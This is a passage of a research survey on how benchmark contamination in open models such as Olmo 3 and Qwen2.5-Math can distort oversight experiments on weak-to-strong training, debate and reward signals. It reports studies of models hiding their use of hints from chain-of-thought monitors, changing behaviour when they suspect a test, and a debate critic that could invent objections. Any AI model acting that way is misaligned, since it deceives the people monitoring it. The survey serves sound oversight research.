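
| Training data | Ai2's filter for test problems | Search by Spiesberger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | None | 1% sample |
| Midtraining | decon | 1% sample |
| Long documents | decon | None |
| Post-training, Instruct | 8-gram rule | All |
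| Post-training, Think | 8-gram rule | Apparently none |
| RL-Zero math problems | Filtered against pretraining and evaluation data | Apparently none |

The largest gap is the pretraining text, which makes up about 98% of the total. Ettinger and colleagues filtered only the later stages. This was a reasonable way to protect benchmark scores with limited effort, given the evidence that models memorize text seen late in training most strongly, but it isn't enough for an experimenter who wants to say that the model never saw a problem. Ai2 also favored science and math pages when it assembled the pretraining text, and repeated the best web pages up to seven times, so a good page of contest solutions might have been repeated.

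Searching the 1% sample can show that duplicates are common, but it can't show that a particular problem was absent from the pretraining text. A page that appears once in that text has a 1% chance of being in the sample, and a page that appears seven times has about a 7% chance.

The Think data is another gap. Ai2 trained Olmo 3 Instruct starting from an early version of Think, so Instruct also learned from the example solutions in that data. Olmo 3.1 Think is the strongest Olmo at math, and anyone who uses it as the subject would have to search this data first.

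Searching the full corpus by meaning would be expensive but possible. The 1% search took about 384 GPU-hours, so a full search would take about 38,000. Ai2's estimate of its training costs implies a price of roughly $2 per GPU-hour, which puts the full search at about $77,000, or less than 3% of the cost of training Olmo 3 32B. Someone would need to do it only once, and other researchers could then look up their own problems. It would be cheaper to pick out the pages with math first and search only those.

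### Solutions written by other models

Much of the text in a modern open dataset comes from models whose training data isn't public. Ettinger and colleagues label more than half of the tokens in Olmo 3's midtraining mix as synthetic, including all of the dedicated math sources. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini wrote worked reasoning for math and coding problems, and Google's Gemini wrote the reasoning in another source. The open-weight model Qwen3 rewrote web pages about math, adding 5.6 billion tokens.

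This gives test problems an indirect way into open data. A closed model that trained on a contest problem and its solution may reproduce part of them when someone asks it to write a practice problem or explain a method, and that output may then end up in the open model's training set. The Qwen models are a particular concern because of the suspicions about their own training data.

A leak of this kind can also put many solutions to the same problem into the training data. For Olmo 3 Think's example solutions, Ai2 used a collection that repeats each math problem 16 times with different solutions, and had the open-weight model QwQ-32B complete the unfinished solutions. If a test problem had been in that collection, Think would have trained on up to 16 solutions to it.

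Researchers can search the text that the teacher models wrote, because it is in the published data, but they can't find out what the teachers had seen. Since a teacher may have reworded a problem, searching by meaning is more important for this text than for copied web pages. Datasets usually record which model wrote which part, so a researcher with limited time could start with the model-written math solutions.

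### Help that a search for duplicates can't find

A model can also benefit from training text that contains nothing like the test problem. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested three models trained on the Pile, the largest being GPT-J with 6 billion parameters. They counted how often each number appeared in the Pile, then asked the models simple questions such as "What is 24 times 18?"

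A model that has learned to multiply should do about as well with 23 as with 24. GPT-J was more than 20 points more accurate with 24, which is more common in the Pile. To summarize such differences, the researchers used this measure:

performance gap = accuracy on the most common 10% of terms − accuracy on the least common 10%

When GPT-J saw two worked examples before each multiplication question, it got 35.9% right overall, with a gap of 77.6 points between common and rarer numbers. For addition, it got 88.2% right and the gap was 16.8 points. The gap disappeared when GPT-J saw eight examples of converting decades to years, probably because it only had to add a zero. Even the rarer numbers appeared millions of times in the training data, so the gaps weren't simply due to the model having hardly seen them.

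Razeghi and colleagues do not claim that frequency causes the difference. Small and round numbers, for instance, are common and also easy to multiply. *Pythia* repeated the analysis with checkpoints, counting only the text each model had seen by that point in training, and found that the link between frequency and accuracy emerged in the larger models. The repeated analysis rules out some other explanations, such as differences in architecture or training data, but not the possibility that common numbers are easier to multiply.

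These models are also much weaker than today's, which can multiply two-digit numbers reliably, so we can learn little about Olmo 3.1 from the size of the gap. The general problem remains, though. Razeghi and colleagues argue that removing test questions that share 13-grams with the training data isn't enough, because accuracy also correlates with much simpler patterns. A search for duplicates wouldn't flag a page just because it contains the number 24.

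So a search can't show that a model had no unfair help. With open data, an experimenter can test for particular kinds of help, for example by checking whether the model does much worse on problems with numbers that are rare in the training data than on problems with common ones. Razeghi and colleagues suggest reporting this gap alongside benchmark scores, though they note that even a gap of zero wouldn't prove that a model reasons.

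### These faults came to light because the data was open

Spiesberger and colleagues argue against concluding from this evidence that Olmo 3 is badly contaminated and that closed models are a safer choice. They could do the study only because Ai2 had published so much, and they warn that treating Olmo as unusually contaminated would create "a perverse incentive against transparency". Ai2 found the GSM8K leak in its own midtraining data and reported it. Outsiders found the ZebraLogic puzzles, and Ai2 fixed the dataset.

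The researchers expect the largest closed training sets to contain more semantic duplicates than Olmo's, because they are bigger and probably include more text that models have reworded on purpose. This is plausible, but nobody outside the companies can check it. Closed developers could be filtering more carefully than they have described, but their published methods give little reason to think so. When Spiesberger and colleagues reproduced the filtering method Anthropic described for Claude Opus 4.5, it removed 0.8% of the CodeForces duplicates and less than 0.1% of the MBPP ones.

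For an oversight experiment on a fully open model, a researcher could search every training stage for exact matches, then have a model judge the 100 texts in each dataset that are closest to each test problem. With 100 problems and five datasets, this takes 50,000 comparisons, which is feasible once someone has indexed the data. The researcher can then report which stages the search covered, how it compared texts and how often the judge was wrong. Readers who doubt the result can run a better search on the same data.

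## Does having seen a problem change the result of an oversight experiment?

Searchable training data is a poor reason to choose a weaker model as the subject if contamination rarely changes the result of an oversight experiment. A made-up weak-to-strong experiment shows how large the change could be. The test has 100 problems, and the strong model has memorized 20 of them. The overseer has memorized none and scores 40% on both the 20 problems the strong model memorized and the other 80.

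| Problems | Overseer | Student | Ceiling | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 clean | 40% | 46% | 64% | 25% |
| 20 memorized | 40% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All 100 | 40% | 56.8% | 71.2% | 54% |

On the clean problems, the student covers 6 of the 24 points between the overseer and the ceiling. On the memorized ones, both copies of the strong model recall every answer, so the student seems to recover the whole gap. For all 100 problems together:

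(56.8 − 40) / (71.2 − 40) ≈ 0.54

An experimenter who didn't know about the memorized problems would report that the student recovered more than half of the gap, even though it recovered only a quarter on the problems it had to solve.

Memorized problems can also make the gap recovered too low. Training on the overseer's labels might teach the student to answer as the overseer would, even when it has memorized a better answer. If the student gets only 9 of the 20 memorized problems right while the ceiling copy still gets all of them, the gap recovered falls to 19%.

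If the overseer has memorized the same 20 problems and gets them all right, its score rises to 52%. The gap recovered is then 4.8 / 19.2, or 25%, the same as on the clean problems. The distortion in the table therefore comes from the strong model having memorized more than its overseer.

### Memory in a debate

Suppose a judge correctly marks 60% of solutions when working alone and 70% after a debate. If the critic has memorized the answers to 20 of 100 problems and always persuades the judge to mark those correctly, the judge's accuracy after debate rises to 76%. Debate then seems to add 16 points when it really adds 10. If only the judge has memorized those answers, it marks the 20 solutions correctly with or without a debate. It then scores 68% alone and 76% after debate, so debate seems to add only 8 points.

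The critic's memory is probably the more serious problem. A critic that remembers the right answer can recognize a wrong one, then work backwards to find the mistake or make one up. The judge hears a confident objection to an answer that is in fact wrong, and researchers count this as a success for debate. A critic checking a superhuman system's work wouldn't have the answer to compare with.

The effect is harder to predict when the experimenter assigns a wrong answer to a debater that remembers the right one. Knowing the right answer might make the debater less convincing, or help it steer the judge away from the step that matters.

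Nobody seems to have measured these effects by deliberately leaking problems to a debater, judge or student. The available evidence comes from ordinary tests and shows how much more often a model answers a problem correctly after training on it.

### How many copies it takes

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) report the most controlled experiment on math in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*. They pretrained dozens of small models, with 34 to 344 million parameters, and added up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set to the training text. With 10 copies or fewer, the models scored about as badly as uncontaminated ones. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to the maximum.

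The models hadn't learned any math from seeing the problems in training. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, accuracy fell to almost zero at every level of contamination they tested.

One hundred copies of the test set made up about 2% of the roughly 6.9 billion tokens used to train the largest model in this experiment. A single copy would make up about 0.00002% of Olmo 3's pretraining mix. But larger models gained more from the same number of copies, and Olmo 3 is 20 to 90 times larger than that model.

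Test scores may also miss smaller effects. Even one copy of the test set in the training data made the correct solutions much easier for most of the models to predict. Their loss on the test set fell below the level that the researchers' fitted curve gives for unlimited training on clean text. The small models still couldn't produce the solutions, but a model that can nearly solve a problem might need only a little help from memorization. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that models this small can't show how memorization combines with real reasoning ability.

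Models reproduced memorized solutions less reliably when they picked each token more randomly. Raising the sampling temperature, which controls this randomness, from 0 to 1 cut the accuracy of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, compared with about 2 for lightly contaminated ones. The drop was larger for longer solutions. With 316 copies in the training data, the largest model's accuracy fell by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on solutions of 400 tokens.

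Oversight experiments often sample several solutions to get some wrong ones, which requires a temperature above zero. This sampling can make a model depart from a solution it has memorized and get the problem wrong, so experimenters shouldn't treat a mistake as a sign that the model hasn't seen the problem. A more capable model would probably make fewer of these mistakes, since it could work out the next step after departing from the memorized solution.

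### Exposure that survives rewording

In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) measured the effect of exposure on larger models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B. The 2,048 tasks were database queries and short Python programs, each with a missing value. The model chose from four options, only one of which made the program work, and nothing in the task indicated which. Singh trained two copies of each model for each type of task. Each copy learned the right values for a different half of the tasks, from 64 training examples per task, so every task had one copy that had seen its answer and one that hadn't.

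Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, from a chance level of about 25%. The gain was almost the same when Singh reworded the tasks, and it was still 2.8 to 5.6 points after changes to the structure of the database or the program's interface.

This result seems to contradict the one on reworded MATH problems because the models had learned different things. The small models in the MATH experiment had memorized long strings of text. Singh's models had learned to connect a task's label with a value, and that connection stayed valid when the wording changed. A model that remembers "Janet's ducks, $18" could likewise use that memory when the problem is reworded.

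The size of Singh's effect is hard to apply to math. Reasoning could not reveal the right value in Singh's test, so exposure was the only way to beat chance. In math, a subject that can already solve a problem gains nothing from remembering the answer. Singh also applied the copies' extra training at less than half strength during the test, and full strength might have given larger effects.

### When leaked problems made little difference

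Ai2 found leaked benchmarks in Olmo 3's midtraining data, which allowed a more realistic test. Ettinger and colleagues trained the same model twice on 100 billion tokens, once with the leaked material and once without. Removing it substantially lowered the scores on Minerva, a version of MATH, and on the reading benchmarks DROP and SQuAD. But the GSM8K score was higher without the leaked material, even though the unfiltered data contained the whole benchmark.

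Marin's developers had seen the same result with GSM8K. They attribute it to the leaked copies being formatted differently from the test. A model that learns to continue a problem in one format may not benefit when tested in another, and may even learn patterns that lower its score. Leaked problems also made no difference on a set of LeetCode programming problems, where the model scored close to zero either way, or on a multiple-choice version of SQuAD that was already too easy.

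Memorized test answers may not explain the whole drop on Minerva. Ai2 removed training data that matched any part of each benchmark, including the official training problems. For DROP alone, this meant more than 60,000 training examples. Some of the lost points may therefore have come from legitimate practice on similar problems.

The comparison also used one run of each kind, so a small difference in either direction could be noise. When Ai2 midtrained its 32-billion-parameter model twice with different random seeds, the two versions differed by about 3 points on GSM-Symbolic.

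Azerbayev and colleagues looked for the same effect without retraining anything. Their math model Llemma, released in 2023, has public training data, so they could split the MATH test problems by whether a run of 30 tokens from the problem or its solution also appeared in that data. Among problems of the same difficulty, they found no clear relationship between having a match and Llemma answering correctly. This suggests that word-for-word matches did little to raise accuracy, but some of the problems without matches may have had reworded copies in the training data, which would have hidden part of any difference.

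Models also forget problems they have seen. When Schaeffer and colleagues continued training contaminated models on new text, up to 16 times the usual amount for a model of that size, the models got worse at predicting the MATH solutions. Bordt and colleagues had reported the same pattern for multiple-choice benchmarks, with models of up to 1.6 billion parameters. A problem that appeared once early in pretraining is therefore less of a concern than one that appeared several times in midtraining or post-training.

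Fine-tuning can also make a model lose memorized answers. When Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their models on MATH's training problems, the lightly contaminated models got better at predicting the test solutions and the heavily contaminated ones got worse. Weak-to-strong training is a form of fine-tuning, and the student and the ceiling copy train on different labels, so they could lose different numbers of memorized answers. That would produce the kind of error in which the student retains 9 answers and the ceiling copy retains 20.

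### Do stable rankings protect the result?

In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) argue that contamination usually raises every model's score by a similar amount. They ranked 47 public models by their scores on the original questions from four benchmarks, including GSM8K, and again by their scores on reworded versions. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places.

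The results are better evidence that the ranking is stable than that every model's score was inflated. The typical difference between models was zero, which is also what we'd expect if most of them had memorized very little. The models, such as Llama 2 and Qwen1.5, are fairly old.

Uneven contamination did change the ranking. Two Llama 2 models that other researchers had deliberately trained on GSM8K's test questions fell 10 and 17 places when Xiao and Cheng switched to the reworded questions. The comparison missed models trained on reworded questions, because those models had no advantage on the original wording, but testing with newly written questions did reveal them.

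For a weak-to-strong experiment, a stable ranking isn't enough. In the example with 100 problems, the order is overseer, student, ceiling with or without the memorized problems, yet the gap recovered goes from 25% to 54%. Much smaller differences matter too. In 95% of Xiao and Cheng's cases, the estimated uneven contamination was at most 3.5 points, too little to disturb a leaderboard. Adding 3.5 points to only the student and the ceiling in the clean part of the example gives:

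(49.5 − 40) / (67.5 − 40) ≈ 0.35

The gap recovered rises from 25% to 35%. Uneven contamination is also more likely in oversight experiments than on leaderboards, because oversight experiments deliberately pair a strong model with a weak one. The strong model is usually larger or newer, and either difference makes it more likely to have memorized a test problem.

Comparing two protocols with the same models, as Elasky and colleagues did, is safer only if memorized answers help the models equally under both protocols.

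### Random rewards that improved math scores

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, June 2025) showed that a model can improve almost as much when its rewards are random as when they are correct. So when a subject improves after training on a judge's verdicts, the judge may not be the reason.

Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open-weight model, with a common form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to each problem, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely and the others less likely. They replaced the usual reward for correct answers with several others, including one decided by a coin flip and one given only for wrong answers. They tested the model on MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems, on which it scored 49.4% before this training.

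| Reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | +29.1 |
| Wrong answer | +24.1 |
| Coin flip | +21.4 |
| Answer in the requested format | +13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin flip therefore produced 74% of the gain that correct rewards did. An oversight experiment that used this model with a judge giving random verdicts would have made the judge seem very effective.

The same training did little for OLMo 2 7B, which improved substantially only when the rewards depended on correct answers. Llama models' scores also mostly stayed flat or fell with uninformative rewards. Many papers at the time tested new training methods mainly on Qwen models, and Shao and colleagues advised checking such results on other model families.

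### Why the coin flips worked on Qwen

Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its responses and then made up the output, because it couldn't run the code. These responses were right 60.9% of the time, much more often than those without code. After training, even with uninformative rewards, the share of responses with code rose to about 90% or more. Simply making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points.

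Clipping, a part of the training method, could explain how random rewards favor code even though, on average, they should push each response up as often as down. Clipping limits how much one update can change a token's probability, typically to within 20% of its old value. For a token with a probability of 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and both apply. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which is impossible to reach, so only the lower limit applies. Likely tokens therefore tend to become even more likely.

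When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, the steady improvement disappeared, though some runs still got better or worse by chance. In their February 2026 revision, they give clipping as the main explanation and write that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposed contamination instead. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of them word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. It also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the incomplete problems. In one case, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B was given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It correctly filled in the rest, about 2²⁴ being a perfect nth power, and gave the right answer, 7.

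General knowledge can't plausibly explain how a model could complete hundreds of competition problems, although completing a text doesn't always prove that the model trained on it. The same model completed 20% of the problems in AIME 2024, but none in AIME 2025 or in LiveMathBench, a set of newer problems. This matches the results with random rewards, which raised the model's score by 10.2 points on AIME 2024, while the gains from all the uninformative and weak rewards on AIME 2025 ranged from −0.4 to 4.5 points.

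Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that couldn't have been in the training data. Correct rewards steadily improved the model on these problems, while random rewards gave unstable results and no reliable gain. This is good evidence that the gains on MATH-500 depended on something other than general math ability. But the generated problems were long calculations with fractions and powers, which are quite different from competition problems, so the two tests differ in more than contamination.

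In both explanations, clipping strengthens whatever the model was already likely to write, whether that is code (Shao and colleagues) or a memorized answer (Wu and colleagues).

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, traced the retrieval of memorized answers to a few middle layers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They could raise or lower the model's scores on contaminated benchmarks by adjusting neurons in those layers. They found no such pattern in Llama or OLMo 2. However, they chose the problems for this analysis by assuming that any problem the model got wrong before training and right afterwards had leaked. The model may have improved on some of those problems for other reasons.

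Part of the gain may come from a low starting score. Wu and colleagues found that the original model scored much higher without its official chat template, and that much of the apparent improvement only brought it up to that level. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object similarly to several reinforcement learning results, arguing that a trained model should at least beat the original model with a good prompt.

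A fourth explanation, from *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), is that random rewards do less harm to strong models because these models give fewer wrong responses that could be rewarded by chance. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, the 2025 paper also found that clipping was too weak to explain the gains and reported gains on models other than Qwen. *Checking the Checkers* describes the question as open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

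### Random rewards can help on new problems too

The most recent results make it harder to treat such a gain as a sign of contamination. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B on newly generated word problems in the style of GSM8K. At the end of pretraining, the model solved 2.5% of them. Correct rewards raised this by 79.5 percentage points on average, and random rewards by only 4.3.

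After 5 billion tokens of midtraining, the model started at 13.5%, and random rewards raised its score by an average of 26.8 points across eight runs. Most of that gain came from four runs that reached 59% or more. Across 12 midtraining checkpoints, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points, and only three checkpoints gained more than 10.

Mao and colleagues also trained the two checkpoints on the same responses with the same random rewards. The later checkpoint still improved more on average. When the responses came from the later checkpoint, it gained 13.7 points and the earlier one gained 2.9. This is evidence against the explanation based on wrong responses, because both checkpoints learned from the same responses.

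In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the problems with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a math problem. The best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run rose above 23%. Neither version contained a problem to remember, so the training seems to have made the model better at using what it already knew. They acknowledge that the model may only have learned to produce its answers more reliably.

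The methods may still have been familiar. A model that had trained on many similar word problems in midtraining might need little help to solve more of them. Since OLMo 2's data is public, researchers could check how many such problems the model had trained on before each of the three checkpoints with large gains.

### What Olmo 3's control run can detect

Ettinger and colleagues used random rewards to check whether Olmo 3 RL-Zero's benchmarks were contaminated. They reasoned that if the training data had included many of the test problems, random rewards would bring out the memorized answers and raise the scores. Scores stayed flat or fell on every benchmark, which the researchers took as evidence that the filtering had worked.

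A flat score after training Olmo 3 with random rewards is useful evidence against the kind of contamination found in Qwen2.5-Math. The main limit is that nobody has shown that random rewards bring out memorized answers in Olmo 3. OLMo 2 7B barely responded to them in the original study, where it started at only 9.0% on MATH-500. The GSM8K leak also shows that Olmo 3 can train on a whole benchmark without scoring higher on it. A flat score could therefore mean either that the benchmarks are uncontaminated or that random rewards don't bring out the answers the model has memorized.

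Ai2 could test this by giving the same random rewards to the model it trained on the unfiltered midtraining data. If that model's scores rose on benchmarks known to have leaked, a lack of improvement in the filtered model would be much more convincing.

The control also can't rule out that the model had seen a particular problem. One leaked problem can change the score on a year's AIME by at most 3.3 points, which would be hard to see among the random fluctuations that Ettinger and colleagues describe. And the control checks only the benchmarks, not whether the model had already seen some of the math problems it practices on.

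A gain in Ai2's control would have been hard to interpret too. Mao and colleagues found that random rewards also produced large gains on new problems at later midtraining checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, so a gain could have come from contamination or from a model that was ready to improve even with random rewards.

Oversight researchers can use random rewards as a baseline. They can train the subject on the judge's verdicts in one run and on the same verdicts, shuffled among the responses, in another. Any improvement in the shuffled run must come from something other than the judge's ability to tell right from wrong, such as memory, formatting or clipping. Results with random rewards vary so much between runs that this would take several runs of each kind.

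The debate-training study by Kenton and colleagues has some of this protection. Its 2.1-point gain from adding a critic is the difference between two runs that both trained the subject on a judge's verdicts, so improvements that any reward would bring out should appear in both. The larger figure of 76%, which measures how far the subject surpassed its judge, lacks this protection.

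## Do results on searchable models carry over to frontier models?

Searching Olmo 3's training data can rule out copied answers, but an experiment on Olmo 3 may still be a poor guide to frontier models. There is little direct evidence, because hardly anyone has run the same oversight experiment on both a fully open model and a closed one. Related work on Pythia and OLMo gives some idea of what is likely to carry over.

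### Weak-to-strong training on hundreds of checkpoints

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested how much pretraining a strong model needs before it can outperform a weak teacher. They trained each of 154 checkpoints of Pythia 6.9B and 317 of OLMo 7B on labels from a much smaller model, such as Pythia 1B or OLMo 1B. One task was to pick the more helpful of two chatbot responses, and the other was to pick the more harmless. For each task, they used 4,000 examples with correct labels, 4,000 for the small model to label and 4,000 for testing.

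The earliest checkpoints did worse than their teacher. Later ones improved steadily and overtook it, and then the scores leveled off and fluctuated. Yao and colleagues call this a phase transition and report that weak-to-strong training essentially failed for the first 15 or so Pythia checkpoints. The 15th checkpoint is from step 4,000 of 143,000, less than 3% of the way through pretraining, because the early checkpoints are close together. The first 11 all come from the first 512 steps.

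A fully trained Pythia or OLMo is therefore well past the point where the effect appears, at least for judging chatbot responses. Math could be different, and Yao and colleagues leave it to future work. Pythia is so weak at math that even its last checkpoint might not outperform a teacher.

They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input, on each checkpoint. Its accuracy correlated with the weak-to-strong results, with an R² of 0.90 for Pythia on harmlessness and 0.44 for OLMo on helpfulness. This correlation may be less informative than it looks, because their main text describes the student as a linear layer on top of a frozen model, which would make the student and the probe nearly the same classifier trained on different labels.

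Yao and colleagues don't describe searching the training data for their test examples. Pythia can't have trained on them, because both datasets date from 2022 and Pythia's training data, the Pile, dates from 2020. OLMo's training data is newer, but both model families showed the same pattern.

### Models that give Bob wrong answers

Older work used Pythia to study whether an overseer can find out what a model knows when its answers are wrong. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly when the name was "Alice". They did this for 12 tasks and eight base models (six sizes of Pythia, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B), producing 96 quirky models.

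In the addition task, Bob mistakenly adds one to the first digit of the sum. Given Bob's name, the model should answer "True" to "12 + 7 = 29" and "False" to "12 + 7 = 19". The researchers then trained probes on the model's activations, using only easy questions with Alice's name, and tested them on hard questions with Bob's. An overseer who can check only easy answers is in a similar situation.

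Each probe's score is the chance that it ranks a true statement above a false one. A probe trained to predict Bob's answers scored 0.53 on average, and one trained on the correct answers to Alice's questions scored 0.87. The best method scored 0.79, recovering about three quarters of the gap between those two scores. On arithmetic, it recovered 88% of the gap for multiplication and 81% for addition, but only 49% for subtraction. The share recovered was larger for more capable base models, which is encouraging for still stronger models.

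Memorization is a minor concern in this design because the probe is supposed to find the knowledge stored in the model, however it got there, and the researchers introduced the wrong answers themselves. But the method needs access to activations, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) repeated the experiments on recurrent networks, which process text with a running memory. This is relevant to Olmicro because 80% of its layers are recurrent.

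### The same hints for Olmo 3, GPT-5.5 and Claude

The closest thing to a direct comparison concerns overseers who read a model's written reasoning. In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) ran the same protocol on eleven models, including Olmo 3 32B, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The models answered GPQA science questions with a hint in the prompt pointing to a wrong answer. The hint either stated that answer (simple) or gave a calculation that led to it (complex).

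An earlier study of Gemini models by Emmons and colleagues found that the models often followed simple hints without mentioning them. They rarely did this with complex hints, apparently because they had to write out the calculation. If that holds generally, overseers have a better chance of catching misbehavior that requires more reasoning.

The direction of the result mostly carried over. All eleven models followed simple hints more often than they chose the same wrong answer without a hint. For most of them, hidden use of complex hints fell to near that baseline. The size of the effect varied widely. Hidden use of simple hints exceeded the baseline by 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and by 38 for GPT-5.5. Olmo 3, gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron 3 showed little or no difference between simple and complex hints, so a researcher who had tested only Olmo 3 would probably have missed the main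 finding.

The models also differed in what they could work out without writing anything down. Most could solve a set of logic puzzles immediately, but Olmo 3 needed written reasoning for the harder ones. On large multiplications, written reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.8's accuracy by at most 12 points, compared with 44 to 56 for GPT-5.5. An overseer who can count on Olmo 3 to write out its work therefore may not be able to count on Claude to do the same. Dhoot and colleagues conclude that developers who rely on reading a model's reasoning have to justify doing so for each model separately.

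These comparisons are rough because each model got its own set of 60 questions, chosen from those it answered correctly in at least two of four attempts. This filter can also select questions whose answers the model memorized, and memorization could make a model less likely to follow a hint. Anyone could search Olmo 3's training data for the questions, but the main text doesn't describe such a search.

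### What else researchers have used Olmo 3 for

Dhoot and colleagues also tested Olmo 3 after each stage of training. The model followed hints most often after it had learned to imitate example answers, but it also disclosed the largest share of the hints it followed at that stage. Preference training made it follow fewer hints and disclose a smaller share of them. Reinforcement learning reduced hint-following further without increasing that share.

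*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) used the same stages to study how models judge sources, which is relevant to their use as overseers. Olmo 3 got better at noticing incoherent descriptions of a study's methods, from 0.44 to 0.61 on the paper's scale, but got slightly worse after preference training. Its ability to notice made-up statistics stayed close to zero throughout.

*Lie to Me* (2026) compared how often 12 models admitted to using a hint that had influenced them. With a Claude Sonnet judge, the rate was 81.0% for Olmo 3.1 32B and 56.9% for Olmo 3 7B. With a two-stage grading method, it was 71.9% for the larger model and 80.2% for the smaller. Because the choice of grader can reverse the order of two models in the same family, a comparison between Olmo and a frontier model has to use the same grader for both.

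None of these studies seem to have searched Olmo 3's training data for their test questions. They used Olmo for its checkpoints or as one more model in a comparison. Researchers in this area have made little use of the searchable data.

### What is likely to carry over

If an open model is strong enough to show an effect, it is reasonable to expect the same direction of effect in a frontier model. A null result in an open model is much weaker evidence, as Olmo 3's results with hints and the weaker pairs in the 2026 debate study showed.

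Explaining why an effect occurs is more useful than measuring its size, because researchers can look for the same cause in other models. Fully open models are particularly good for finding such explanations. In September 2026, Ai2 described how the company Goodfire investigated why preference training had made Olmo more willing to comply with harmful requests. Goodfire traced part of the change to individual training examples in which the preferred response complied and the rejected one didn't. It then tested whether changing the data would help. Another developer could check its own preference data for the same pattern, even if the effect is larger or smaller in its model.

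Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes a similar method for studying abilities. Glenn Matlin and Chandreyi Chakraborty estimated how much 5.68 million of Olmo 3's training documents had influenced its answers on four benchmarks. They then had the model unlearn the literary texts that seemed to matter most for social reasoning. Its score on the social reasoning benchmark fell further than when it unlearned random literary texts. To try this with math, an oversight researcher could have a debater unlearn the worked solutions closest to the test problems and check whether the judge's accuracy changes.

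Effect sizes probably won't carry over to frontier models, and neither will results about behaviors seen mainly in stronger models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked for responses in which a model mentions that it may be in a test. In 3,000 responses from each model, Olmo 3 7B adapted its behavior for that reason only about six times, and the 32B model four times. The other four models in the study, all with downloadable weights, did this just as rarely. A researcher can't learn much about how to catch a behavior from so few examples.

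### Nineteen mistakes to catch

If OLMo 2 32B oversees Olmo 3.1 32B, a researcher can search both models' training data and sort the problems by whether they appear in the subject's data, the overseer's, both or neither. The main result should come from the problems that appear in neither.

On MATH, the overseer would solve 49.2% of the problems and the subject 96.2%. That looks like a useful gap, but on 500 problems it leaves few mistakes for the overseer to catch:

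500 × (1 − 0.962) = 19

If the overseer catches around half of the 19 mistakes, the 95% confidence interval is about 22 percentage points either way, so it is hard to tell a good overseer from a mediocre one. An overseer that wrongly rejects 5% of the 481 correct solutions also produces 24 false alarms, more than the number of real mistakes. And if the answer key is wrong for 1% of the problems, about five of the 19 may not be mistakes.

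Using all 5,000 MATH test problems would give about 190 mistakes and narrow the interval to 7 points either way. A harder test produces more mistakes from fewer problems. Olmo 3.1 scores 53.4% on Omega, so 500 Omega problems would give about 233 mistakes. But Ai2 drew on Omega for Olmo 3 RL-Zero's training problems, so the researcher should search Olmo 3.1's post-training data with particular care.

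Even in a well-designed experiment of this kind, the two models may make the same mistakes, because the same developer built both, partly from similar sources. Searching the training data cannot fix this problem, and a human overseer would probably make different mistakes.

### Subjects with much less to search

Another option is to train a subject on so little text that a thorough search becomes easy. Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026), in *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*, did something close to this to find out how much of a model's success on contests comes from post-training alone. They trained the Qwen2.5 architecture from random weights using only Open Math Reasoning, a public set of about 3.2 million questions with worked answers.

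Without any pretraining, the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 74.4% of MATH-500, compared with 90.1% for the same model with normal pretraining. A 7-billion-parameter version got 43% on AIME 2024. Post-training data alone can therefore teach a model a lot of contest math, which is another reason to include it in any search.

The small model would get about 128 MATH-500 problems wrong. Having trained only on math solutions, it would probably be useless in a debate, but it could be a student in weak-to-strong training. The dataset's developers had already removed questions that closely resembled benchmark problems, and a researcher could compare every question the model trained on with every test problem by meaning. But other models wrote the solutions, so benchmark material could still have leaked in through them.

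Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026), in *Nothing from Something*, went furthest in keeping math out of the training data. They wanted to test whether a model could work out how zero behaves without having seen it in arithmetic. They removed every web text that contained symbols such as "+" or "=" and turned most numbers into words, which left 45% of the documents. They then trained a model the size of GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on this text and taught it single-digit arithmetic without zero. It couldn't solve problems with zero, but it needed only about half as many examples to learn them as a model trained on no text. A sentence like "two plus two is four" could still have passed the filter, and a model this small that is just learning to add is of little use for studying oversight.

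### Running one protocol on both kinds of model

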